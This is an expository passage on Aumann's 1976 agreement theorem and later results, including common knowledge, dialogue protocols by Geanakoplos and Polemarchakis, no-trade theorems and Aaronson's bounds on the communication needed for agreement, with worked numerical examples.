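# Aumann's agreement theorem: "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) and the results that followed

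## Aumann's 1976 definition of common knowledge and his theorem

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability and game theory about when two people can hold different probabilities for the same event. Suppose they start with the same probabilities, called priors, and each then learns something in private. Their revised probabilities may differ, but they must be equal if each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), a four-page paper in *The Annals of Statistics*, and summarized it in a phrase that stuck: people with the same priors "cannot agree to disagree".

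To state the theorem, Aumann had to define precisely what "and so on without end" means, and his definition of *common knowledge* has been at least as useful as the theorem itself. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, count the "no-trade" results of economics among the theorem's uses. According to these results, traders with the same prior will not speculate against each other merely because their private information differs. Pacuit and Yang also mention that the theorem has helped work out what players must know about one another to reach a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game.

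### Four states and two people

The framework starts from a set of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be, including what each person has learned. An *event* is a set of states, and it occurs if the true state is in the set.

Aumann illustrated the framework with four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. He attached no story to them, but the following one fits. A friend hides a marble at random in one of four boxes in a row, labeled α, β, γ and δ in order. She whispers to person 1 whether the marble is in the left-hand pair or the right-hand pair, and to person 2 only whether it is in the last box. Both people know what sort of thing she tells the other. She then asks each of them how likely it is that the marble is in one of the two end boxes, which is the event A = {α, δ}. The marble is in fact in box α.

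What a person might learn forms an *information partition*, a division of all the states into non-overlapping cells. The person learns which cell holds the true state and nothing more. Person 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}; person 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. The *common prior* is the one probability distribution over states that both start from before learning anything, here 1/4 for each state. A *posterior* is the probability a person gives an event after conditioning the prior on the cell they are in. With p for the prior and Pᵢ(ω) for the cell of person i at state ω, the posterior for A is

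qᵢ(ω) = p(A ∩ Pᵢ(ω)) / p(Pᵢ(ω)),

which is just the share of the cell's probability that belongs to A. In the example this gives:

| True state | Person 1's cell | Person 1's posterior for A | Person 2's cell | Person 2's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

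At the true state α, then, person 1 puts the chance at 1/2 and person 2 at 1/3.

In this framework, a person *knows* an event when their whole cell lies inside it, so that the event occurs at every state they still think possible. Person 2's posterior is 1/3 at α, β and γ. Person 1 thinks only α and β are possible, so person 1 knows that person 2's posterior is 1/3. Person 1's posterior is 1/2 at every state, so person 2 knows that too. Each person therefore knows the other's posterior even though the two posteriors differ, so the theorem would be false if it required only that people know each other's posteriors.

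But person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's posterior. Person 2 cannot rule out γ, and if the marble were in γ, person 1 would have heard "right-hand pair" and could not tell whether person 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

### From mutual knowledge to common knowledge

An event is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. It is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but believes that no other student knows. Once one of them says it aloud, every student knows that the others know too.

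The extra levels can change what people can work out. In a puzzle from the same article, some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Suppose two diners are messy. Each can see the other, so each already knew what the cook announced. But neither knew that the other knew it, because each thought her own face might be clean, and then the other would have seen only clean faces. After the announcement, each waits at the first ring to see whether the other wipes her face. When neither does, each concludes that her own face must be messy too, and both wipe at the second ring. With k messy diners, the same reasoning takes k rings.

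Before Aumann's paper, the philosopher David Lewis had described common knowledge informally, and under that name, in his 1969 book *Convention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical treatment of the idea, in a 1967 technical report.

Aumann replaced the endless list of conditions, which is awkward to check, with a single condition on sets. One partition is coarser than another if merging cells of the second produces the first. The *meet* of two partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than both. It can be built by merging overlapping cells from the two partitions until no overlaps remain. Under Aumann's definition, an event E is common knowledge at a state ω if E contains the cell of the meet that includes ω.

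A six-state example from the economist Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), illustrates the meet. Person 1's partition has the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and person 2's has {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Two states are in the same cell of the meet if a chain of states connects them, where each state shares a cell with the next in at least one person's partition. States 1, 2 and 3 share a cell in person 1's partition, 3 and 4 share one in person 2's, and 4 and 5 share one in person 1's, so all five are connected. State 6 is alone in both partitions. The cells of the meet are therefore {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}.

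The endless chain can be worked out by hand for the event E = {3, 4, 5, 6}. Both people know E at states 4, 5 and 6. Both know that both know it only at 5 and 6, because at 4 person 2 thinks the state may be 3, where person 1 would not know E. At the next level only state 6 is left, and it remains at every level after that. The meet gives the same answer in one step, since {6} is its only cell contained in E. At state 5, therefore, both people know E and both know that both know it, but E is not common knowledge.

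### Why the two definitions match

Aumann proved the equivalence using reachability, a notion much like the ant's walk. A state ω′ is *reachable* from ω if there is a sequence of cells, taken alternately from person 1's partition and person 2's, in which the first cell contains ω, the last contains ω′, and each overlaps the next.

If C is person 1's cell at ω, then "person 1 knows E" means that E contains C. "Person 1 knows that person 2 knows E" means that at every state in C, person 2's cell lies inside E, so E must contain every cell of person 2's that overlaps C. "Person 1 knows that person 2 knows that person 1 knows E" requires E to contain every cell of person 1's that overlaps one of those. Each further "knows that" extends the requirement to the other person's cells that overlap the ones already included. All the sentences in the endless chain are therefore true at ω exactly when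 E contains every state reachable from ω. Sentences that begin with person 2 add no further requirement, because person 2's cell at ω already overlaps C.

It remains to show that R, the set of reachable states, is the cell of the meet that contains ω. Aumann asserted this without proof, but the argument is brief. If R contains a state, it contains both people's cells at that state, because adding either cell to the chain reaches every state in that cell. Chains can also be reversed, so the states fall into separate groups, with every state in a group reachable from every other. These groups form a partition coarser than both people's. It is the finest such partition, because in any partition coarser than both, the cell containing ω must contain C, then every cell of person 2's that overlaps C, and so on along every chain until it contains all of R. Grouping states by reachability therefore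 gives the meet.

Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, argue one half of the equivalence by its contrapositive. If the meet cell contains a state outside E, some finite chain leads to that state, and the person at the end of the chain would not know E. So when common knowledge fails, it fails at a specific level, given by the length of the chain.

Aumann's chain alternates between the two people, while other writers use "everyone knows that everyone knows". Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that both chains are equivalent to the definition by sets, and therefore to each other.

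Pacuit and Yang use another equivalent definition, based on *self-evident* events, which are events that everyone knows whenever they occur. E is common knowledge if some self-evident event has occurred and E follows from it. This helps explain how people with finite minds could satisfy infinitely many conditions, since nobody has to think through the levels one by one. Aumann's example is two people who are both present when something happens and see each other there.

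### The theorem and its proof

In Aumann's theorem, two people have a common prior p. If it is common knowledge at a state ω that person 1's posterior for the event A is r₁ and person 2's is r₂, then r₁ = r₂.

For the proof, let P be the cell of the meet that holds ω.

1. The meet is coarser than person 1's partition, so P is a union of whole cells of person 1's. Call them C₁, C₂, and so on. They do not overlap.
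2. It is common knowledge that person 1's posterior is r₁, so the event "person 1's posterior is r₁" contains all of P. Person 1 would therefore have the posterior r₁ in every one of these cells, not only in the one that holds the true state.
3. By the definition of a posterior, p(A ∩ Cⱼ) = r₁ · p(Cⱼ) for each cell Cⱼ.
4. Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = r₁ · p(P).
5. Dividing by p(P) gives r₁ = p(A | P). Aumann assumes that the cells have positive probability, so the division is legitimate.
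6. P is also a union of whole cells of person 2's. The same steps give r₂ = p(A | P), and so r₁ = r₂.

The online essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* gives an intuitive explanation of the averaging in steps 3 to 5. Someone who has the common prior and knows only that the true state is in P would assign probability r₁ after learning person 1's information, whatever it turned out to be, so they must assign r₁ already. By the same reasoning with person 2's information, they must assign r₂. The common prior gives them only one probability, so r₁ and r₂ are equal. Liang notes that the proof extends to any finite number of people.

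In the marble example, {α, β} overlaps {α, β, γ}, which overlaps {γ, δ}, so every state is reachable and the meet has a single cell containing all four states. Person 1's posterior is 1/2 throughout that cell, which equals p(A | P) = 2/4. Person 2's posterior is 1/3 on {α, β, γ} but 1 on {δ}. Step 2 therefore fails for person 2, because there is no single r₂ to take outside the sum. Person 2's average posterior over the cell is still 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as person 1's, but person 2's actual posterior at α is 1/3.

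Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because "once one has the appropriate framework, it is mathematically trivial". The proof is indeed simple. It only multiplies out a fraction and adds up, because the definition of common knowledge already forces each posterior to be constant over the same set P. Aumann also thought the result was not quite obvious intuitively, which seems right. The two people may have seen quite different things, and neither has to tell the other what they saw or be able to guess what the other saw. One would expect that two honest posteriors based on different evidence could differ even when each was fully known to the other. The marble example shows that they can differ with one level of mutual knowledge, and that ruling this out takes the whole infinite chain.

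The argument also assumes that each person knows the other's partition, though not which cell the other is in. The announcement of CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), a meeting for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, includes common knowledge of the partitions in its statement of the theorem. Aumann held that the assumption does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets their information. Liang shows how this works in a small case. Suppose the state is 1 or 2, and person 1 always learns which but is unsure whether person 2 does. Liang splits each state into two versions, one where person 2 is informed and one where person 2 is not. Person 1's cells group the two versions of each state together, while person 2's cells separate 1 from 2 only in the informed versions. Person 1's uncertainty about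 person 2's partition is now uncertainty about the state.

In 2026 a computer also checked the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group from the company Axiom Math had formalised it in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. The files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* include the output of the company's automated prover and a version that people tidied by hand. A news story, *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), reported that the work had turned up an assumption that Aumann stated but did not prove. The headline overstates the finding, since a theorem can rest on stated assumptions, and Kominers's colleagues told him that Aumann knew about this one. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader, Michael Frank Martin, observed that the formal version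 needs less than a common prior. The steps above bear this out, because the two people's priors need to agree only on p(A | P), which is used at the end. Priors that differ elsewhere would work just as well.

### The coin

Aumann closed with an example in which the two people do talk. They consider a coin of unknown bias, and their common prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A is the event that the next toss comes up heads. With this prior, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses gives A the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

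Suppose each person makes one toss in private. Person 1 gets heads and updates to 2/3, while Person 2 gets tails and updates to 1/3. They tell each other these numbers. Since each knows that the other made exactly one toss, each can infer the other's result from the number. Both now know of one head and one tail, and update to 2/4 = 1/2.

Aumann remarks that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge. Here, it becomes common knowledge that their posteriors were 2/3 and 1/3, but by the time both have heard, neither still holds the posterior they announced. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

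In the second version each makes several tosses, and neither knows how many the other made. Suppose both made four, with person 1 seeing HHHT and person 2 seeing HTTT. The rule gives 4/6 and 2/6, so they announce 2/3 and 1/3, as before. This time neither can infer the other's tosses from the announcement. Person 2's 1/3 could come from a single tail, one head in four tosses, or two heads in seven. Person 1's revised posterior would then be 4/7, 1/2 or 6/13 respectively. Aumann thought that they should clearly make some revision, but that it was not clear the revised posteriors would be equal.

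He gave no figures for the revision, but a simple case can illustrate it. Suppose the common prior is that each person, independently, gets either one toss or four, with equal chances. Person 1, holding HHHT, hears person 2 announce 1/3. Given what person 1 has seen, a single toss would come up tails with probability 1/3, while four tosses would show exactly one head with probability 8/63. The odds are therefore 21 to 8 that person 2 had only one toss, and person 1's new posterior is 21/29 × 4/7 + 8/29 × 1/2 = 16/29, or about 0.55. By symmetry, person 2's is 13/29, or about 0.45. They are closer but still disagree, and they announce their new posteriors. If person 1 had seen only a single toss that landed heads, the new posterior would have been 47/98, so person 2 can infer from 16/29 that person 1 saw three heads in four tosses. Person 1 likewise infers that person 2 saw one head in four.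 Together they have four heads in eight tosses, and both arrive at 5/10 = 1/2.

Aumann claimed that this happens in general, and that by his result the exchange "will continue until these posteriors are equal". The paper does not prove this claim, and the theorem alone does not imply it. The theorem rules out unequal posteriors that are common knowledge, but it leaves open whether a series of announcements ever makes the current posteriors common knowledge, or whether they might keep changing forever without becoming equal. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis settled the question for finite partitions in 1982.

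## How exchanging opinions leads to agreement: Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982

In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall that in the summer of 1977 neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe Aumann's paper. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), they proved the claim at the end of that paper, that two people with a common prior and finite information partitions will reach the same posterior just by telling each other their current posteriors and revising them.

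### The standard protocol

In the *standard protocol*, two people take turns announcing their current posterior, and each updates on what the other has said. Both speak truthfully, and both know this. Suppose person 1 has just spoken. Person 2 works out at which states person 1 would have announced that number, and discards all the others. In symbols, person 2's new cell is

P₂′(ω) = P₂(ω) ∩ {ω′ : q₁(ω′) = q₁(ω)}.

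Person 2 conditions the prior on this smaller cell and announces the result, and person 1 then does the same with person 2's number. Each treats the other's number as evidence about what the other might have seen, rather than averaging the two numbers.

In the marble example, the two people are discussing whether the marble is in an end box. If it is in α and person 1, who knows only the pair, speaks first, the exchange goes as follows.

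| Announcement | Where the speaker would have said something else | Boxes still open |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1: 1/2 | nowhere | α, β, γ, δ |
| Person 2: 1/3 | in δ, person 2 would have said 1 | α, β, γ |
| Person 1: 1/2 | in γ, person 1 would have said 0 | α, β |
| Person 2: 1/2 | nowhere | α, β |

Person 1 says "1/2" twice, but person 2 learns something only from the second answer. The first time, person 1 would have said 1/2 after hearing either pair. Person 2's answer then rules out δ, so if person 1 had heard "right-hand pair", they would now know that the marble was in γ, which is not an end box, and would say 0. Person 1 says 1/2 again, so person 2 rules out γ and moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

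### Why the exchange must end in agreement

Suppose person 2 has just announced r₂, and let S be the set of states at which all the announcements so far would have been the same. S is a union of person 2's current cells, and person 2's posterior is r₂ in each of them. Now person 1 announces r₁. If person 1 would have announced a different posterior at some state in S, the announcement removes that state from S, along with the rest of person 1's cell containing it.

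If person 1 would have said r₁ throughout S, announcing it rules out no states in S. Then S is a union of whole cells for each person, and each person's posterior is constant on it. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge, so r₁ = r₂ by Aumann's theorem. Person 2 learns nothing from r₁ and repeats the same number, so neither person changes their mind again.

With finite partitions, S can lose cells only a finite number of times, so eventually an announcement removes nothing and the two agree. Polemarchakis (2016) adds in *Rational Dialogs* that the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of cells in person 1's partition. An announcement that removes nothing guarantees agreement only from the second announcement on. In the marble example, person 1's opening "1/2" removed nothing, but the exchange continued because person 2 had not spoken and might still have had either of two posteriors.

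With infinite partitions, the exchange may go on forever. Nielsen proved in 1984 that the two posteriors still converge to the same number with probability 1, and Pawlowitsch and colleagues have extended his result to approximate agreement, including cases where noise garbles the messages. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) credits Bacharach and Cave with showing that people can also reach consensus by announcing things other than probabilities, as long as the rule that produces the announcements satisfies a condition like the "sure-thing principle" of decision theory. Under that principle, someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event occurs should also make it without knowing whether it occurs.

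### Long stand-offs

The exchange can show no sign of progress until its last step. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed a case in which the two people have different posteriors, each repeats their own unchanged for n − 1 steps, and then they agree.

A longer row of boxes shows how this can happen. Number eight boxes from 1 to 8, and let A be the event that the marble is in box 1, 4, 7 or 8. Person 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and person 2's are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. The marble is in box 1. Person 1's posterior is 1/2 in every cell, while person 2's is 1/3 in the first two cells and 1 in the last. They take turns announcing their posteriors, starting with person 1, and the announcements are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2.

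Although both people repeat their numbers, each repetition rules out more boxes. Person 2's first "1/3" removes boxes 7 and 8, and person 1's reply removes 5 and 6, because in those boxes person 1 would by then have said 0. Person 2's second "1/3" removes box 4, and person 1's third "1/2" removes box 3. The announcements remove boxes from the far end of the row inward, and person 2's posterior changes only when they remove box 3, which is in person 2's own cell. Doubling the row in the same pattern adds one more exchange of 1/2 and 1/3. The diners with messy faces learned from the silence at the first ring in much the same way.

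### Agreement without all the information

*Pooling* means telling each other all the underlying information instead of only the posteriors. In the marble example, pooling would have given the same posterior as the exchange, 1/2, because the two people's cells at α have only α and β in common. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that exchanging posteriors can end at a different number from the one pooling would give.

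Suppose two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that both dice show the same number. Whatever a person has rolled, the other die matches it with probability 1/6. Both say 1/6, and neither learns anything, because each would have said 1/6 after any roll. Their posteriors are now equal and common knowledge, so the exchange ends. If they had told each other their rolls instead, both would have known whether the dice matched.

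Slightly uneven dice remove the problem. If both dice show the numbers from one to six with probabilities of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.0 percent, someone who has rolled a six announces 17.0 percent, which no other roll would produce. The listener infers the six, compares it with their own die and answers 0 or 100 percent.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, with probability 1, the exchange leads in one step to the posterior that pooling would give, so cases like the fair dice are rare. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this probability is over information structures, not over the states within one. An announcement can conceal something useful only if two of the speaker's cells give exactly the same posterior, strictly between 0 and 1. This requires the prior probabilities to satisfy an exact equation, and probabilities drawn at random from a continuous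 range almost never do.

This sense of "rare" may not mean much in practice, because dice makers aim for the symmetry that causes the problem, and people seldom state probabilities to three digits. If the two people with uneven dice rounded to whole percentages, rolls of three, four, five and six would all produce "17 percent".

When two people can agree on an opinion other than the one they would hold if they pooled their information, the outcome may depend on who speaks first. Polemarchakis gives an example of this, and another in which a public announcement leads them to agree on such an opinion. A simplified version of his examples shows both effects. A marble is in one of five boxes, all equally likely. From left to right, the upper shelf holds a red box and a blue one, and the lower shelf holds a blue, a red and a blue. Person 1 learns which shelf the marble is on, and person 2 learns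 its position from the left. They discuss whether the marble is in a red box, and it is in the red box on the upper shelf.

If person 1 begins by saying 1/2, person 2 can infer that the marble is on the upper shelf, since person 1 would have said 1/3 for the lower one. Person 2 then knows the box and says 1. If person 2 begins by saying 1/2, this rules out only the third position. One red and one blue box remain on each shelf, so person 1 also says 1/2 and the exchange ends. The outcome when person 1 begins changes if someone first announces to both that the marble is not in the last box on the lower shelf. Both already knew this, but it was not common knowledge. Once it is, person 1 would say 1/2 on either shelf, so person 2 can no longer infer the shelf from the answer. Both end at 1/2, whereas without the announcement they would have reached certainty.

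### Any finite conversation could be rational

In 2023 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, building on Polemarchakis's 2016 paper, proved that two rational people could produce almost any record of announcements. For any finite sequence of probabilities announced in turn, with one restriction, there is a set of states, a common prior and a pair of partitions with which they would announce exactly that sequence and agree at its last number. The restriction is that once somebody announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof, and someone who knows the speaker to be rational has to accept it. Someone who stays short of certainty may be 99.9999 percent sure of one thing and, at the next turn, 99.9999 percent sure of the opposite.

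The proof works backward from the last announcement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis illustrate it with the dialogue 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, in which two people keep giving the same number and then both switch to another. A slightly simplified version of their table has 132 equally likely states. The true state is in the top left cell. Person 1 learns its row and person 2 learns its column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
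|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 in A, 3 outside | – | 24 outside | – | – |
| Row 2 | 24 outside | 8 in A | – | – | – |
| Row 3 | – | – | 8 in A | – | 24 outside |
| Row 4 | – | 24 outside | – | 8 in A | – |

The construction starts with only the top left cell. If both people know they are in it, both say 9/12 = 3/4, and these are the last two announcements.

We can make person 2 say 1/4 before these announcements by adding 24 states outside A to column 1, in a new row. Person 2's posterior then falls to 9/36 = 1/4. Person 1 still says 3/4. Person 1 would have said 0 in the new row, so person 2 can discard the added states and also says 3/4.

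Columns 2 and 3 add the next "1/4", which is person 1's. Column 2 contains only states in A and column 3 only states outside A, in numbers that make the probability of A 1/4 in both rows. Person 2 now learns nothing from person 1's announcement. When person 2 replies "1/4", person 1 can rule out both new columns, because person 2 would have said 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3. The exchange then continues as before. Rows 3 and 4 add another "1/4" from person 2 in the same way, and columns 4 and 5 add person 1's opening "1/4".

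The same step works for any number between 0 and 1. The added states always go into cells where the next speaker would be certain, so any reply that is less than certain rules them out.

The agreement in this dialogue can break because the first four matching numbers are not yet common knowledge. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) uses the term "lasting agreement" for the point after which further exchange cannot change what the people report, and notes that people may agree and then disagree again before they reach it.

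The theorem also covers conversations in which an expert repeats the same opinion while the other person's opinion keeps changing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare these conversations to Plato's dialogues, where Socrates' partner may move away from the answer before coming back to it.

So someone who has only the transcript of a finite exchange cannot show that either speaker is irrational, unless one of them fails to accept an announced probability of 0 or 1. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find some hope in this for polarized public debate. That seems too optimistic, because the proof relies on states and a prior invented to fit the transcript. An observer who knows roughly what two people could have learned, and how likely it was, can reject most such explanations as far-fetched. The theorem shows how little can be inferred from the announced probabilities without that knowledge, but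 it gives no reason to think that any particular quarrel is rational.

An observer could learn more from an endless transcript than from a finite one. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, studied exchanges in which both people announce their posteriors at the same time in every round. They confirmed that any finite part of such a record is consistent with a common prior. But if the two people have a common prior and their posteriors stay clear of 0 and 1, then with probability 1 the gaps between their announcements add up to a finite total. Gaps of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their sum grows without limit. Two people whose announcements followed this pattern would converge on the same number, and each could be learning rationally, but an observer could conclude that they started with different priors.

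### Betting

The same reasoning applies to bets. Two people with different probabilities for an event can always design a bet that each expects to win. But Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, showed that if they have a common prior and know each other's partitions, discussing whether the bet is acceptable reveals enough that they will not both accept it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a similar theorem for markets. If risk-averse traders agree on how to interpret new information and have already made every trade that could benefit them all, private information that arrives later gives them no reason to trade again, even though their posteriors now differ. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two people consider an even bet of one dollar on an event, and a signal from 1 to 5 bears on how likely it is. When the signal is 3, person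 1, who wins if the event happens, knows only that the signal is 3 or 4 and gives the event probability 2/3. Person 2 knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives the event probability 1/3, so both like the bet. But person 2 would recognize a signal of 1, which strongly favors the event, and refuse. If person 1 knew only that the signal was 1 or 2, person 2's acceptance would show that it was 2, where the event is unlikely, so person 1 would refuse too. Similar reasoning from the other end leads person 2 to refuse at 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only at 3, where the event has a probability of exactly 1/2, so anyone even slightly averse to risk declines.

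## How much talk and computation agreement takes: Aaronson, 2005, and later work

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange of posteriors ends, but not that it ends within a human lifetime. In his talk *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson recalls a conjecture he had posted on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's weblog, that in some cases two people would have to exchange nearly as many bits as they know between them, even to agree approximately. If so, honest and rational people might disagree simply because they lack the time to talk. Aaronson refuted the conjecture in that talk and, at greater length, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005).

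### A limit on the number of messages

Aaronson's two people estimate a quantity f that has a value between 0 and 1 in every state. If f is 1 in the states where an event occurs and 0 elsewhere, each person's estimate is their posterior probability of the event. The two people *(ε, δ)-agree* if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ under the common prior.

Aaronson considers probable approximate agreement more fundamental than exact agreement. He thinks the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about the probability of a given rise in sea level and, with probability 3/4, end up with estimates within 1/4 of each other.

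Aaronson proved that the standard protocol, with people exchanging estimates instead of posteriors, leads to (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Let x be the estimate person 1 announces, and let y be person 2's estimate after hearing it. Both depend on the state, and E is the average over all states, weighted by the prior.

1. Take all the states at which person 1 would have announced the same x. The average of f over them is x.
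2. Person 2 has heard x, so each of person 2's new cells lies entirely inside this set. In each cell, y is the average of f, so the average of y over the whole set is x too.
3. It follows that E[xy] = E[x²]. Multiplying out the square then gives E[(y − x)²] = E[y²] − E[x²].
4. If the two do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, x and y differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, so E[(y − x)²] is more than δε².
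5. Each message sent during disagreement therefore raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². That average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

In the marble example, the average squared estimate is 1/4 when person 1 first speaks, 1/3 when person 2 replies, and 3/8 when person 1 speaks again. It then stops rising because the two now agree, whichever box holds the marble.

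For ε = δ = 1/4 the limit is 64 messages, and for ε = δ = 1/10 it is 1,000. The limit is the same whether each person knows ten facts or ten billion. This is surprising because two people who each hold n bits generally need to exchange about n bits to compute a typical function of them, even to within 1/10 of the right value. Agreement takes less communication because the two people's estimates only have to be close to each other, and both may be far from the estimate they would reach by pooling their information.

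The guarantee allows for long conversations in some states, provided the prior gives those states little probability. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, they may be the ones that come up. Aaronson conjectures that in some cases any protocol would need on the order of n bits to bring the two people within ε of each other in every state. He describes his result as a proof that both people enter the conversation expecting to agree. The common prior also matters. Without one, the limit that Nayebi derives in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) grows with the number of states.

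The limit also applies only to the first time the two agree, and they may disagree again later. In his talk, Aaronson imagines Alice saying that they now agree and can stop, and Bob replying that her wish to stop has changed his mind. Aaronson's solution is to choose in advance a random point among the first 1/(δε²) messages at which the conversation will end. The average squared estimate can rise by at most 1 in total, so the chance of a gap larger than ε, averaged over those messages, is at most δ.

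### What to expect from a reply

Step 2, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson, shows how little these exchanges resemble ordinary arguments. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90 percent. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to average 90 percent, though it might turn out to be 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows. In an ordinary argument, she might hope to move him only to 10 or 15 percent.

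Aaronson states this as a fact about Alice's own expectation, which is slightly too strong. Step 2 averages over every state in which Alice would have said 90 percent, so it gives the expectation of someone who has heard her number but doesn't know her private information. Alice can share that expectation if nothing else she might have learned would have led her to the same number. But in the marble example, either pair leads person 1 to say 1/2, and person 1 already knows that the reply will be 1/3. The limit on messages still holds, because its proof uses only the average in step 2.

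### Messages of two bits

An exact estimate may have infinitely many digits, so even a few messages could involve a huge amount of communication. Aaronson avoids this with two-bit messages that compare the speaker's estimate with that of an imaginary third person, Charlie. Charlie has the same prior and hears every message but has no private information, so both people can work out his current estimate. The speaker says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

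The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). Aaronson proves this by tracking the average squared estimates of all three people and showing that at least one of these averages keeps rising until the two speakers agree. His constant is 3,072, which he did not try to improve, so for ε = δ = 1/4 the guarantee is 196,608 messages instead of 64.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) puts the communication for a similar protocol at order 1/ε bits. The bound looks different because ε there stands for a quarter of the average squared gap between the estimates. In the earlier notation, an average squared gap of δε² is enough for (ε, δ)-agreement, so the bound is again of order 1/(δε²).

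### Whether a faster protocol exists

Some conversation is unavoidable. Suppose two people each hold a random whole number from a very large range, and both estimate the sum of the two numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Aaronson shows that each must send the other on the order of log(1/ε) bits to convey roughly where in the range their number lies. For ε = 1/1000 and δ = 1/2, that is about seven bits each way, compared with an upper limit of two million messages.

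The standard protocol sometimes needs nearly as many messages as the upper limit allows. In Aaronson's example, each person privately tosses a long row of coins. The quantity they estimate starts at 1/2 and moves up or down by 2ε according to person 1's first toss. It then moves up by 2ε if person 1's first toss matches person 2's first, and down by 2ε if it doesn't. The next move compares person 2's first toss with person 1's second, and so on down the rows. At the start, person 1 knows the first move and person 2 does not, so their estimates differ by 2ε. Person 1's announcement reveals the first toss and closes that gap, but person 2 can now work out the second move, which opens a new gap of 2ε. The quantity has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits the length of the rows, but they can still be long enough to require almost 1/ε² messages.

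Aaronson calculated that another protocol, the *attenuated protocol*, needs only two messages here, each with a fixed number of bits however small ε is. Each person describes their first few tosses in a single message, but the further along the row a toss is, the more likely they are to replace it with a random one. In his talk a year earlier, Aaronson had conjectured that the standard protocol was always the best.

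The gap between log(1/ε) and 1/ε² is very wide. Aaronson asked whether there is a case where every protocol needs a number of bits polynomial in 1/ε, such as 1/ε or 1/ε², and the question appears to still be open.

### Networks

Parikh and Krasucki showed in 1990 that more than two people can also reach agreement when each talks only to certain others, provided that messages can travel from anyone to anyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and that every link keeps being used. Their theorem gives no limit on how long agreement takes.

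For N people, Aaronson fixes the order of the messages. They pass along the links toward one chosen person, then back out to everybody, and this cycle repeats. Every pair (ε, δ)-agrees after a number of messages of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links that a message has to cross between any two people. Ten people in a line have d = 9, so Nd² is 810. If nine of them are instead each linked only to the tenth, d is 2 and Nd² is 40.

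### Computing the estimates

A short conversation helps little if each message takes too long to compute in practice. If a state consists of n bits, there can be 2ⁿ states, and a Bayesian has to average over them. Aaronson therefore asked whether people with limited computing power could also reach agreement.

Two people could agree trivially by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2, so Aaronson set a stricter standard. Their conversation must be practically indistinguishable from one between perfect Bayesians, even to a referee who has unlimited computing power and knows the true state. He assumes that each person can calculate f, the quantity they are estimating, in any state. He also assumes that each can draw random states from those that either person would consider possible, given what that person might have learned.

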